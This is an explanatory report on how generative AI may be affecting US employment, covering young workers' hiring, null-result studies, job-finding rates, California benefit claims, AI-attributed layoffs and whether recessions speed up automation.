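Job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, which fits a correction after the pandemic hiring spree. Frank and colleagues hypothesize that a tax change also contributed, though they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. From 2022, US firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once, which made developers more expensive to employ in the short run.

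Neither explanation accounts for much outside software. The payroll study's gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, Tucker finds the link between exposure and lower youth hiring in most sectors, and unemployment risk also rose among office staff and engineers. The decline has also sped up. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by roughly 4% per year after that.

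Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. Beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know the job. Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* describes a study of one company in which software engineers who shared an office received 18% more feedback on their code. The company hired more experienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring younger people when the offices reopened.

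In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that it is premature to blame AI for the decline in early-career hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home. They found that the fall in the early-career share of new hires is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI adoption, according to the University of Warwick's summary, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026). NPR (2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have come to a similar view.

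This conflicts with the payroll study, where allowing for remote work removes only a small part of the gap. However, one study measures how many young people have jobs in an occupation, while the other measures their share of new hires. Suitability for remote work and exposure to AI are also hard to separate, because work that a person can do alone at a screen is easy to do from home and often easy for a language model. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the minority of occupations that are easy to do from home but hard for a language model, or the reverse.

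Offshoring could produce much the same pattern. An employer that has learned to manage an analyst working from home in Ohio may find that a cheaper one in another country will do as well. Frank and colleagues do not include offshoring among their rival explanations. Controlling for remote work would only partly account for it, because not every job that can be done from home is easy to move abroad. The offshoring explanation has had too little testing to accept or dismiss.

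### The studies that find nothing

Several research groups have looked for AI's effects in the Current Population Survey, the best known being the Budget Lab at Yale. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted in step with AI's arrival either. Brookings says the mix has been changing about as fast as it did after 1984 and 1996, the early years of commercial computing and the commercial internet.

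Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. The group also published the Google economists' paper. Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study, found no clear relative fall in employment across all ages. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers with the highest observed exposure, although TechInformed notes that they saw tentative signs of slower hiring for workers aged 22 to 25.

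An effect should be easiest to find among recent graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, reasoning that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces use AI for an effect to show. The unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. However, they found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

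These are all null results, meaning the estimates cannot be distinguished from zero. How reassuring they are depends on how large an effect the studies could have missed.

### What the null results rule out

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, start from how little time AI was saving. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%, which is easy to miss among several years of ordinary fluctuations.

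Meng and Chen call this extreme case full conversion. In the period relevant to the Budget Lab comparison, an hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. Under full conversion, an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. The benchmark of 0.36 is the share of jobs lost divided by the share of work done with AI.

They then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with survey data up to early 2026. The largest ratio the data allow is 0.39, or about 3.9% of jobs in the same occupation. This is higher than 0.36, so the null result does not rule out that employers converted all the time saved into job losses.

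Employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% relative to the comparison group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of nearly 8%. On Meng and Chen's assumptions, full conversion would have produced a relative fall of about 4.6%, which is just inside that interval. Their version of Chandar's comparison is less precise, with an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

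The Budget Lab result narrowly fails to rule out full conversion, in which employers turn all the time saved by AI into job cuts. One variant of the calculation did rule it out until Meng and Chen increased the number of random resamples from 499 to about two million, which moved the bound back above the benchmark. Even a bound of 0.30, which would rule out full conversion, would still allow employers to have turned more than 80% of the saved time into job cuts. The data are also consistent with no job losses, and the best single estimate is that exposed occupations did slightly better than others.

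Both numbers depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- AI time rises in proportion to observed exposure, so an occupation with twice the exposure spends twice the share of its hours on AI. Across 22 broad occupation groups, the actual relationship looks much flatter. If it is flatter within those groups too, the exposed and comparison occupations differ less in AI use, and the employment data rule out even less than the 0.39 suggests.
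- An hour of AI use has the same effect on jobs in every occupation.
- Exposed and other occupations would have grown equally without AI. If higher interest rates or remote work held back the exposed ones, the estimate overstates the damage from AI, and if something else was helping them, it hides some of it.
- Displaced workers do not take jobs in the comparison group, which would inflate the gap as it can in the payroll study.

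Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they made several of their choices after seeing the results. Their calculation is better read as showing that the published null results are weak than as measuring how weak they are.

Unemployment rates are even less sensitive to job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. In Meng and Chen's scenario, a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed, and 45% of the unemployed find work or leave the labour force each month. At those rates, unemployment would stay one point higher only if employers displaced about 1.8% of the workers in exposed occupations every month, or more than a fifth in a year. Much smaller losses could continue for years without being detected.

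The Danish study could have missed less by this measure. Encouraging staff to use chatbots raised use by about 35 percentage points, and users saved about 3% of their time, so encouragement saved roughly 1% of all working hours. The largest early-career job loss compatible with the data is about 0.36% of all jobs. If only young workers lose jobs, Danish employers can have turned at most a little over a third of the saved time into job cuts, or around 40% on a more cautious estimate of the difference in use. This assumes that people who took up chatbots because they were encouraged to saved as much time as other users.

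None of this contradicts the fall in young people's employment that the payroll study and Tucker report. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their employment would barely change the result of a comparison covering everyone from 18 to 64. The null results make it unlikely that AI had caused large job losses across all ages by early 2026, but they don't rule out smaller losses. The decline among young workers is real, but AI may not be the cause, since Meng and Chen cite similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

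### Why later effects may be larger

Most of this evidence comes from a period when AI systems were much weaker than today's. Tucker's employment data end in mid-2025, and Frank and colleagues' data on benefit claims end in October 2025.

That same October, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

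The 41.3% score is not the share of jobs AI can do, because a freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a delivery, while most employees also deal with colleagues, customers and problems that nobody has written down. Brookings notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data because businesses first had to change how they worked. Adoption is faster than that in some places. Two thirds of Texas firms reported using AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier (Smith, 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*).

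Frank and colleagues say explicitly that their finding describes the past and is not a forecast. The same is true of Meng and Chen's benchmark, which counts the minutes employees report saving when they use AI themselves. It would therefore miss a whole project completed by an agent if the firm never hired anyone to do it.

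## Are workers being laid off, or are they not being hired?

So far the evidence for slower hiring is much stronger than the evidence for layoffs, in the payroll study and elsewhere. A firm that gives work to an AI system can lay off the people who used to do it, or it can keep them and stop replacing those who leave. Either way it ends up with fewer staff, but slower hiring hurts people without jobs, rather than the firm's current staff. These include graduates, parents returning to work and anyone who has already lost a job for another reason.

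Slow hiring also means that people who are laid off take longer to find work. If nobody leaves the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at s/(s + f), where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the job-finding rate. With s at 1% and f at 25%, unemployment is 1/26, or 3.8%, and the average job search lasts four months. If f falls to 20%, unemployment rises to 4.8% and the average search lasts five months, even though workers are losing their jobs at the same rate as before. If s rises to 1.25% instead, unemployment also reaches 4.8%, but the average search still lasts four months. If both happen, unemployment reaches 5.9%, and more people lose their jobs and face a five-month search on average.

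### Job-finding and job loss in exposed occupations

Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated layoff and hiring rates for workers with different levels of AI exposure in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They used the Current Population Survey from 2012 to May 2026 and gave each worker and job seeker two scores. The first is the Eloundou exposure score of their current or last occupation. The second measures AI adoption in their industry by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI or machine-learning skills. Ahn and Carollo measure adoption by industry because the people who install AI are often not the people it replaces. For example, a firm might hire software engineers to build a chatbot that takes over from its customer service staff.

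The adoption score is rough. It misses AI use by existing staff, and it can count job advertisements that mention AI only because the employer uses AI to screen applicants. Ahn and Carollo also build it from the mix of occupations in each industry, so an industry with many software developers scores high regardless of whether its own employers use AI. But the score correlates well with a Census Bureau survey of firms' AI use.

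The table shows their results by exposure alone. The monthly rates are averages for the whole period, and the last column gives the change in the unemployment rate since the end of 2022.

| Share of tasks exposed | Examples | Share of labour force | Monthly job loss | Monthly job-finding | Change in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Cooks, cleaners | 34% | 2.0% | 27.7% | +0.4 points |
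| 25–50% | Nurses, truck drivers | 43% | 0.9% | 27.3% | +0.4 points |
| 50–75% | Accountants, office clerks | 19% | 0.8% | 24.0% | +0.6 points |
| 75% or more | Software developers, bookkeepers | 4% | 0.8% | 24.4% | +1.4 points |

Workers highly exposed to generative AI have long been less likely to lose their jobs than cooks or cleaners, but slower to find new ones. Since the end of 2022, their job-finding rate has fallen persistently, and by more than other groups' rates. Their job-loss rate has edged up only slightly more than other groups' rates. Ahn and Carollo find a similar pattern when they also account for AI adoption. The unemployment rate rose by just under one percentage point among workers with high exposure and high adoption, who make up about a quarter of the labour force, and by 0.4 points among those low on both measures.

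Employed people in exposed occupations are also moving to new employers less often. From 2025, the most exposed workers who stayed with their employer became more likely than others to report that their duties had changed. Firms seem to be hiring fewer people and reorganising the work of their existing staff.

These results seem to conflict with Frank and colleagues' finding that exposed workers' unemployment risk levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Part of the difference may arise because unemployment benefits usually last 26 weeks at most. If exposed workers are searching for longer, more of them will drop out of the benefit records while the household survey still counts them as unemployed.

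The 1.4-point rise is uncertain. The most exposed group is only 4% of the labour force, so its unemployment rate depends on a small sample, even though Ahn and Carollo average it over 12 months. The comparison between groups also depends on how first-time jobseekers with no recorded occupation are treated. When Ahn and Carollo assign them exposure scores based on age, education and similar characteristics, the rise in the least exposed group grows from 0.4 to 0.9 points, which halves the gap between the top and bottom groups. The main results also cover only moves between employment and unemployment. They leave out people who go straight from a job to outside the labour force, as some older workers may be doing. They also leave out people who enter work from outside the labour force, and Atkinson and Yamco attribute the fall in young people's employment mainly to fewer people entering work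 this way.

Ahn and Carollo also compared workers of the same age, sex and education from 2023 onwards. The monthly chance of finding a job was 7.7 percentage points lower for unemployed people high on both AI scores than for those low on both. Most of this gap probably existed before 2023, since the raw difference between the two groups averaged 5.6 points over the period from 2012. In another check, Ahn and Carollo allowed for remote work, and exposed workers still found jobs more slowly. But remote work appears to raise the monthly chance of finding a job by 73 points in that calculation, which is not believable, so the check does little to rule out remote work as the cause.

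### Has AI raised the natural rate of unemployment?

The natural rate is the unemployment that remains when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump. Some of it exists because finding a job takes time. The rest, called structural unemployment, exists because job seekers don't match the vacancies. Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022, or about 340,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

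To get this figure, the paper splits each group's job-loss rate (s) and job-finding rate (f) into a lasting trend and a temporary cycle. It puts the trends into the formula s/(s + f) and averages the results across groups. It then repeats the calculation with some groups held at their December 2022 level to measure how much each contributed. Workers high on both AI scores account for 0.12 points of the rise, and exposed workers in low-adoption industries account for another 0.05.

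This method attributes every lasting change among exposed workers since 2022 to AI, including any that remote work caused. It also assumes that cycles last three years. The fall in job-finding had already lasted about that long, so a long slump in white-collar hiring could look like a permanent change.

A second estimate starts from theory. If some job seekers have much better prospects than others, it suggests that people can't easily move to where the jobs are, and structural unemployment should be higher. In Ahn and Carollo's model, the increase is approximately

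U / (α × f × √(2π)) × (the increase in the spread of job-finding chances),

where U is the unemployment rate, f is the job-finding rate, and α measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. They attribute a 0.8-point increase in the spread to AI since late 2022. With U at 4%, f at 0.3 and α at 0.3, structural unemployment rises by 0.14 points. With α at 0.5, it rises by 0.09.

The two estimates are close, but the second adds less support than it might seem to. Ahn and Carollo estimated a single relationship between the AI scores and job-finding for all of 2023 to 2026 and applied it to every month. The exposure scores are also fixed over time. The spread therefore widens mainly because demand for AI skills has grown faster in some industries than in others, and would have widened even if exposed workers' chances of finding a job had stayed the same.

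Ahn and Carollo say the uncertainty is considerable and interpret their results as a sign that the natural rate could rise. They also report that job-finding and the number of vacancies per job seeker improved in the first half of 2026 for workers high on both AI scores. They suggest that employers had held back on hiring because they were unsure about the economy and about what AI could do, and may now be less unsure. If so, some of the 0.2 points will prove temporary. But among the most exposed 4%, moves between employers were still falling after they had begun to pick up elsewhere in late 2025.

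### Benefit claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims show layoffs more directly, because people generally qualify only if they lost a job through no fault of their own. The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, and the state's employment department run a monthly tracker of these claims. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Claimants choose their last occupation from a list, and the tracker scores that occupation for its potential exposure, using the Eloundou scores, and for how much people use Claude for its tasks. Scores in the top quarter count as high exposure.

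Statewide, claims from highly exposed occupations have not surged since ChatGPT's release. These occupations made up 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, and Hyman and colleagues find no statistically significant increase. In the newest data, for October 2026, the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows the three-month average of claims from these occupations falling from about 50,500 to 49,800 on the potential measure and from 65,800 to 64,500 on the measure of Claude use. Both falls are within the range of recent fluctuations.

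Some groups have fared worse. Claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. Claims also rose sharply in the information and professional services industries. A rise this concentrated could easily be too small to see in national averages like Ahn and Carollo's.

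The peak in mid-2023 fits the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom better than it fits AI, and in the Bay Area the average exposure of claimants had started to rise months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic explains the first jump but doesn't explain as well why claims were still high in 2026. Claims could also be high because more graduates now work in exposed jobs. The tracker counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in each occupation, so the count would rise even if each graduate were no more likely to be laid off.

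To check that the tracker would detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs and cut staff between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the layoff dates from the notices that US law requires before a mass layoff. Claims from these employers ran at about 100 a week before the layoffs and jumped in the week they happened, with highly exposed workers over-represented. About 58% of the affected employees claimed within ten weeks, after allowing for normal turnover.

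The tracker can detect a mass layoff of office workers, but it can't show that AI caused one, because Hyman and colleagues chose the six employers partly based on what those companies had said. Smaller cuts spread over hundreds of firms would not produce a visible jump. Like other benefit records, the tracker misses most first-time jobseekers, so it is of little use for measuring hiring.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

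Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Market and economic conditions were the most common reason, at 33%.

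From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI, about 21% of the total. In the same months of 2025, the figure was 54,694, less than 5%, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). The share rose so steeply partly because total announced cuts fell by 41%. AI-attributed cuts are few compared with ordinary turnover. They averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while about 1.7 million Americans went from a job to unemployment in October.

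The monthly figures swing widely because a few large companies can dominate them. AI accounted for 25% of cuts in March but only about 3% in October. November's jump may largely reflect Procter & Gamble, which said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led all states with 15,790.

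Because the plan runs to 2030, it does not mean that 15,000 people lost their jobs in November. The company could make many of the cuts by not replacing people who leave, which would appear in the labour market as slower hiring. Automation in a supply chain may also mean robots and older software as well as generative AI.

Earlier in 2026, most of the companies that named AI as a reason for job cuts were in technology, including Block, Snap and Atlassian. Insurers are now naming it too. Allstate plans to cut staff as part of an AI efficiency programme, and the insurance industry announced 5,711 job cuts in November, its highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how they work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years,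 report says* (2026).

### How far to trust the stated reason

A company may attribute layoffs to AI when the main cause is something else. "We are automating" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak", and it helps justify what the company has spent on AI. But a company that is replacing people with AI may prefer to call it restructuring. Naming AI could frighten the remaining staff, whose cooperation the company needs to make the technology work, and attract criticism from politicians and customers.

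Layoffs often have more than one cause. In Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025), Andy Challenger noted that some industries were correcting their pandemic hiring just as AI arrived. Suppose a software company has 150 more people than it needs, and AI can now do the work of another 50. If the company lays off 200 people and names AI as the reason, a count based on stated reasons will show 200 layoffs due to AI, four times the true number. If it calls the layoffs a restructuring, the count will show none.

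Firms have fewer of these motives when they answer surveys privately. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks businesses in its region every August how AI has changed their workforce. In 2026, 4% of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, while about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. No manufacturers reported AI layoffs. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) describes retraining as firms' main response. About 13% of service firms had hired more people because of AI, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*.

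These percentages count firms, not workers, so a large bank counts the same as a small accountancy practice. They do suggest that reduced hiring is nearly four times as common as layoffs among service firms. They also give a reason to discount announcements about the future. In the 2025 survey, 13% of firms expected AI layoffs in the coming months, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the share that reported any a year later was less than a third of that. (The periods don't match exactly, because the 2026 question covered only the previous six months.)

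*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff, according to Gallup data reported by Revell (2026) in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. Many mentioned restructuring or the elimination of their role. These layoffs could include cases where AI had taken over the work without the worker knowing, because workers usually know only what their employer tells them.

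A company's stated reason for cutting jobs is more believable when outsiders can check it. Challenger and the job-data company Lightcast say that a plan must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). If an insurer says that software now processes its simple claims, outsiders should be able to see whether it still handles as many claims with fewer people, or has started advertising the same jobs again, perhaps in another country. Slower hiring is harder to check because companies seldom announce or explain a decision not to fill a vacancy.

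## Do recessions speed up the replacement of workers by machines?

So far, employment in exposed jobs has weakened mainly through slower hiring, while the economy was still growing. A recession could change that. Some economists argue that firms put off reorganising while business is good and do it when sales fall, so jobs disappear in bursts even when the technology improves gradually. US evidence on earlier technologies fits this argument fairly well, but evidence from other rich countries mostly does not.

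### Why firms might wait for a downturn

A new system costs more than its purchase price, because staff serve fewer customers while they learn it and rearrange their work. Suppose installing new software stops an office's work for a month and then saves $5,000 a month. The savings take 40 months to make up the lost earnings if the office would otherwise have earned $200,000 that month, but 12 months if a slump has cut that figure to $60,000.

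Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, list several other reasons from economic theory why recessions might speed up this replacement. Managers who were busy expanding turn their attention to efficiency. Layoffs normally hurt a firm's reputation and lose some of its staff's experience, but a large enough fall in sales can make them worthwhile. Some firms with older methods close, and their customers go to competitors with newer ones.

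Recessions can also slow automation. Firms in a slump are short of cash, and software that processes orders saves less when there are fewer orders. Replacing people also saves less if high unemployment holds wages down. Theory therefore cannot settle whether recessions speed up automation overall.

### Routine jobs in American recessions

The best-known evidence that recessions speed up this replacement comes from *The Trend is the Cycle* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012). The paper studied the long decline of middle-skill occupations in the United States, such as clerical and factory work, where many tasks are routine enough for a machine to do. It found that essentially all of the job losses in these occupations came during downturns. The same occupations also account for the "jobless recoveries" after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–09, when output grew again but employment lagged.

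This timing could arise even if firms automated no faster in recessions. For example, an occupation might lose 1% of its jobs to technology every year, while the business cycle adds 1% in each of eight good years and takes away 4% in each of two bad ones. Employment would then be flat in the good years and fall by 5% in each bad year. All the losses would come in the recessions, and none of the jobs would come back. Jaimovich and Siu's own model also produces bursts of job loss from gradual technological change. It makes little difference to the workers, since either way they lose their jobs when new ones are scarce, which also tends to lower their later earnings.

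In *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019) use US data from 1976 to 2013 to support the link between the disappearance of routine work and weak job recoveries. They grouped occupations by how employment moved over the business cycle, and the two resulting groups roughly matched routine and non-routine work. Employment in both groups began to behave differently around 1990. Without that change, it would have recovered better after all three recessions between 1990 and 2013. But since non-routine jobs changed too, the disappearance of routine work may not be the whole explanation.

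### Job advertisements after 2007

Hershbein and Kahn tested this more directly. If recessions speed up technological change, employers should change more in the places a recession hits hardest. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 381 US metropolitan areas, covering 2007 and 2010–15. To measure how hard the recession hit each area, they combined its earlier mix of industries with each industry's national job losses, which keeps out local influences such as migration. They compared an area at the 90th percentile of this measure with one at the 10th.

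Between 2007 and 2010, the share of job advertisements asking for a particular level of education rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit area, or 16% of the 2007 average. The gap was still 4.1 points in 2015, although unemployment rates had converged by then. Demand for experience followed the same pattern, and demand for computer skills and for cognitive skills such as analysis each rose by about 2 points more. These increases occurred within occupations, so they do not simply reflect a shift towards skilled jobs. Detroit and Pittsburgh, for example, had similar requirements in 2007, but by 2010 education and experience requirements had risen by nearly 10 points more in Detroit, the harder hit of the two.

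Hard-hit areas also adopted personal computers faster after the recession, and the firms that invested most were more likely to raise their job requirements. The effect on jobs depended on the kind of routine work. In hard-hit areas, layoffs rose sharply among production workers, and their employment stayed low. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs had only a modest rise in layoffs and no relative fall in employment. Employers demanded more skill for these office jobs and paid relatively more, so the recession mainly changed who could get them.

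A simpler explanation is that employers become pickier when they have plenty of applicants. Sasser Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, working with a version of the same data, found that requirements fell again as the labour market improved. Hershbein and Kahn reply that this conclusion relies heavily on a brief dip in 2012. They also find that 60–70% of a firm's increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010 was still there in 2015, which is hard to explain if employers were only taking advantage of a slump. But hard-hit areas had not fully recovered by 2015. The share of less-educated people in work there was still about one point behind, so some of the pickiness may have lasted longer in those areas.

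The recession also explains only part of the wider change. Nationally, the share of job advertisements with an education requirement rose from 34% in 2007 to an average of 57% in 2010–15. Comparing areas cannot show how much of that increase the recession caused.

If change does come in bursts, retraining becomes harder to organise. The Upjohn Institute, Hershbein's employer, quotes the two economists on this point in *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, its summary of their study. Gradual change would also leave people needing new skills, but far fewer at any one time.

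### Recoveries outside the United States

If technology causes jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because they adopted much the same technology and also lost middle-skill jobs. Graetz and Michaels (2017) tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* using data on 28 industries and 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011.

After 1985, total hours worked grew about 0.3 percentage points less in the first year of a recovery than in earlier recoveries, and about 0.5 points less in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant. First-year GDP growth was lower by a wider margin, about 1.1 points. Jobs did not recover more slowly than before 1985 in industries with more routine tasks or in industries where robots could do more of the work.

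The United States on its own looks different. After 1985, hours in a US industry one standard deviation more routine than average grew about 2 points less in the first year of a recovery, compared with the earlier pattern. Graetz and Michaels therefore confirm Jaimovich and Siu's result for the United States but find that it does not extend to developed countries in general.

The international result is imprecise, since the margin of error around the 0.3 points would allow a slowdown of more than a full point. There is also some sign that industries with a lot of computer equipment recovered jobs more slowly in the first year. Still, technology alone is a poor explanation for a pattern that is clear in only one country. Graetz and Michaels suggest that American firms may adopt technology differently, or that American policies and institutions matter. Weaker unions may have made it easier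 to replace workers in a downturn. If so, a recession could lead to more AI layoffs in the United States than in countries where dismissing people is harder.

### Weak demand as the whole explanation

In *Slow Recoveries*, Galí, Smets and Wouters (2012) doubt that the American recoveries were jobless. They compared the first year after each of the eleven US recessions between the Second World War and 2009.

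| Average growth in the first year of recovery | Before 1990 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| Employment | 2.5% | −0.1% |
| GDP per worker | 4.9% | 2.7% |

In the recoveries after 1990, employment grew less because the whole economy grew less. GDP per worker grew more slowly than in earlier recoveries, whereas it should have grown faster if firms had been producing more with fewer people. The usual relationship between GDP growth and unemployment did not change noticeably either. Using a model of the economy, Galí and colleagues attribute the slower growth mainly to weak demand during the recoveries. On this view, stronger spending would have brought back most of the missing jobs.

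This is a strong objection to the idea that machines were holding down total employment, but a weaker one to Jaimovich and Siu's account of which jobs disappeared, because weak demand can limit how many jobs return while technology determines which kinds do. The model also defines "demand" broadly, and the largest contribution comes from changes in how efficiently the economy produces new capital goods, which many people would call technology.

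Panovska (2017), in *What Explains the Recent Jobless Recoveries?*, partly combines the two views. She finds that demand recovered weakly after the recessions since 1984 and that employment had become more sensitive to demand. The way firms adjust their workforce had changed, but her result does not show that automation was the reason.

### Young workers in earlier downturns

The recent decline of young workers in jobs exposed to AI looks much like what happened in two earlier recessions. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government employment records from 21 states to compare workers aged 22–24 with workers aged 35–44 around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. It looks at the fifth of industries that are most exposed to AI today.

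| Change in log employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Relative decline of the young | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers, minus the same gap for older workers. For the recent period that is (−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069), or −0.178 allowing for rounding, which means young workers' employment in exposed industries fell about 16% relative to the comparison groups. In the earlier episodes the relative falls were about 15% and 18%.

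A fall of this size has happened twice without generative AI, so its size is not evidence that AI caused the latest one. But the three declines may have had different causes, since the earlier two came with recessions and the recent one did not. Between 2004 and 2019, the figure almost always lay between −0.084 and +0.083 in three-year periods outside the 2007–09 recession, so something unusual has happened since 2022. Possible causes include AI and higher interest rates.

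The gap may also have come from something that affected broad sectors and had little to do with AI exposure. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

The episodes differ most clearly in what happened to older workers. In exposed industries, their employment fell by about 7% in both earlier episodes but has recently risen by about 2%, a rise that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Compared with older workers in other industries, however, those in exposed industries have done worse this time than in either earlier episode. In the earlier episodes, older workers' employment fell just as much in other industries because the whole economy was shrinking. Recently it has grown by about 7% in other industries, leaving exposed industries almost 5 percentage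 points behind.

Meng and Chen also tried to separate hiring from departures. If they count only new hires who are still on the payroll at the end of the quarter, hiring accounts for about 60% of the net movement of young workers out of exposed industries, relative to the comparison groups, both recently and after 2001, but only about a fifth after 2008. If they include people who start and leave within the same quarter, departures account for most of the movement in all three periods. Both methods give the same net change, so these records cannot show whether employers stopped hiring young people or kept them for less time.

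### What could be different with generative AI

The last recession in the United States was in 2020, before ChatGPT's release. Germany's economy shrank in 2023 and 2024, and Britain had a brief recession in late 2023. Both downturns were mild and came when few firms relied on generative AI, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a deep recession now.

Cost is one reason the next recession could differ from past ones. Graetz and Michaels found that investment in information technology, like other investment, falls in recessions. This has probably limited how much firms automate during them. Generative AI requires less money up front because firms can subscribe or pay for what they use. The larger expense is often reorganising a team's work, which costs less in a slump. Many firms may have put off this reorganisation, but a recession would not remove the legal limits and the need for human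 checking that also hold back the use of AI.

AI also affects different workers. After 2007, routine office jobs survived partly because staff took on more analytical tasks, many of which a language model can now do. Workers in occupations highly exposed to AI are slow to find new jobs, so layoffs on the scale that factory workers suffered in 2008–09 would leave many of them looking for work at the same time.

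A recession might start in the AI industry itself. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a "double whammy" in which a crash in AI investment causes a recession, which then pushes employers to replace more people with AI. The crash could also slow that replacement, because AI companies that could no longer raise money easily might have to charge more for their models or spend less on improving them.

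## What does losing a job in a weak labour market cost?

American men laid off from long-held jobs when unemployment was 8% or higher lost an average of 2.8 years' pay over the next 20 years, compared with about one year's pay for those laid off when unemployment was below 5%. These layoffs took place between 1980 and 2005, before generative AI, but they are the best available guide to what AI displacement would cost workers in a recession.

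### How economists measure the loss

Comparing a worker's new pay with their old pay understates the loss, because most people would have had raises if they had stayed. Suppose a machinist earned $50,000 before a layoff and earns $48,000 five years later, while similar machinists who kept their jobs have gone from $50,000 to $56,000. The layoff is costing the machinist $8,000 a year, even though their pay is only $2,000 lower than before. The difference between the two measures is especially large for young workers, whose pay normally rises fast.

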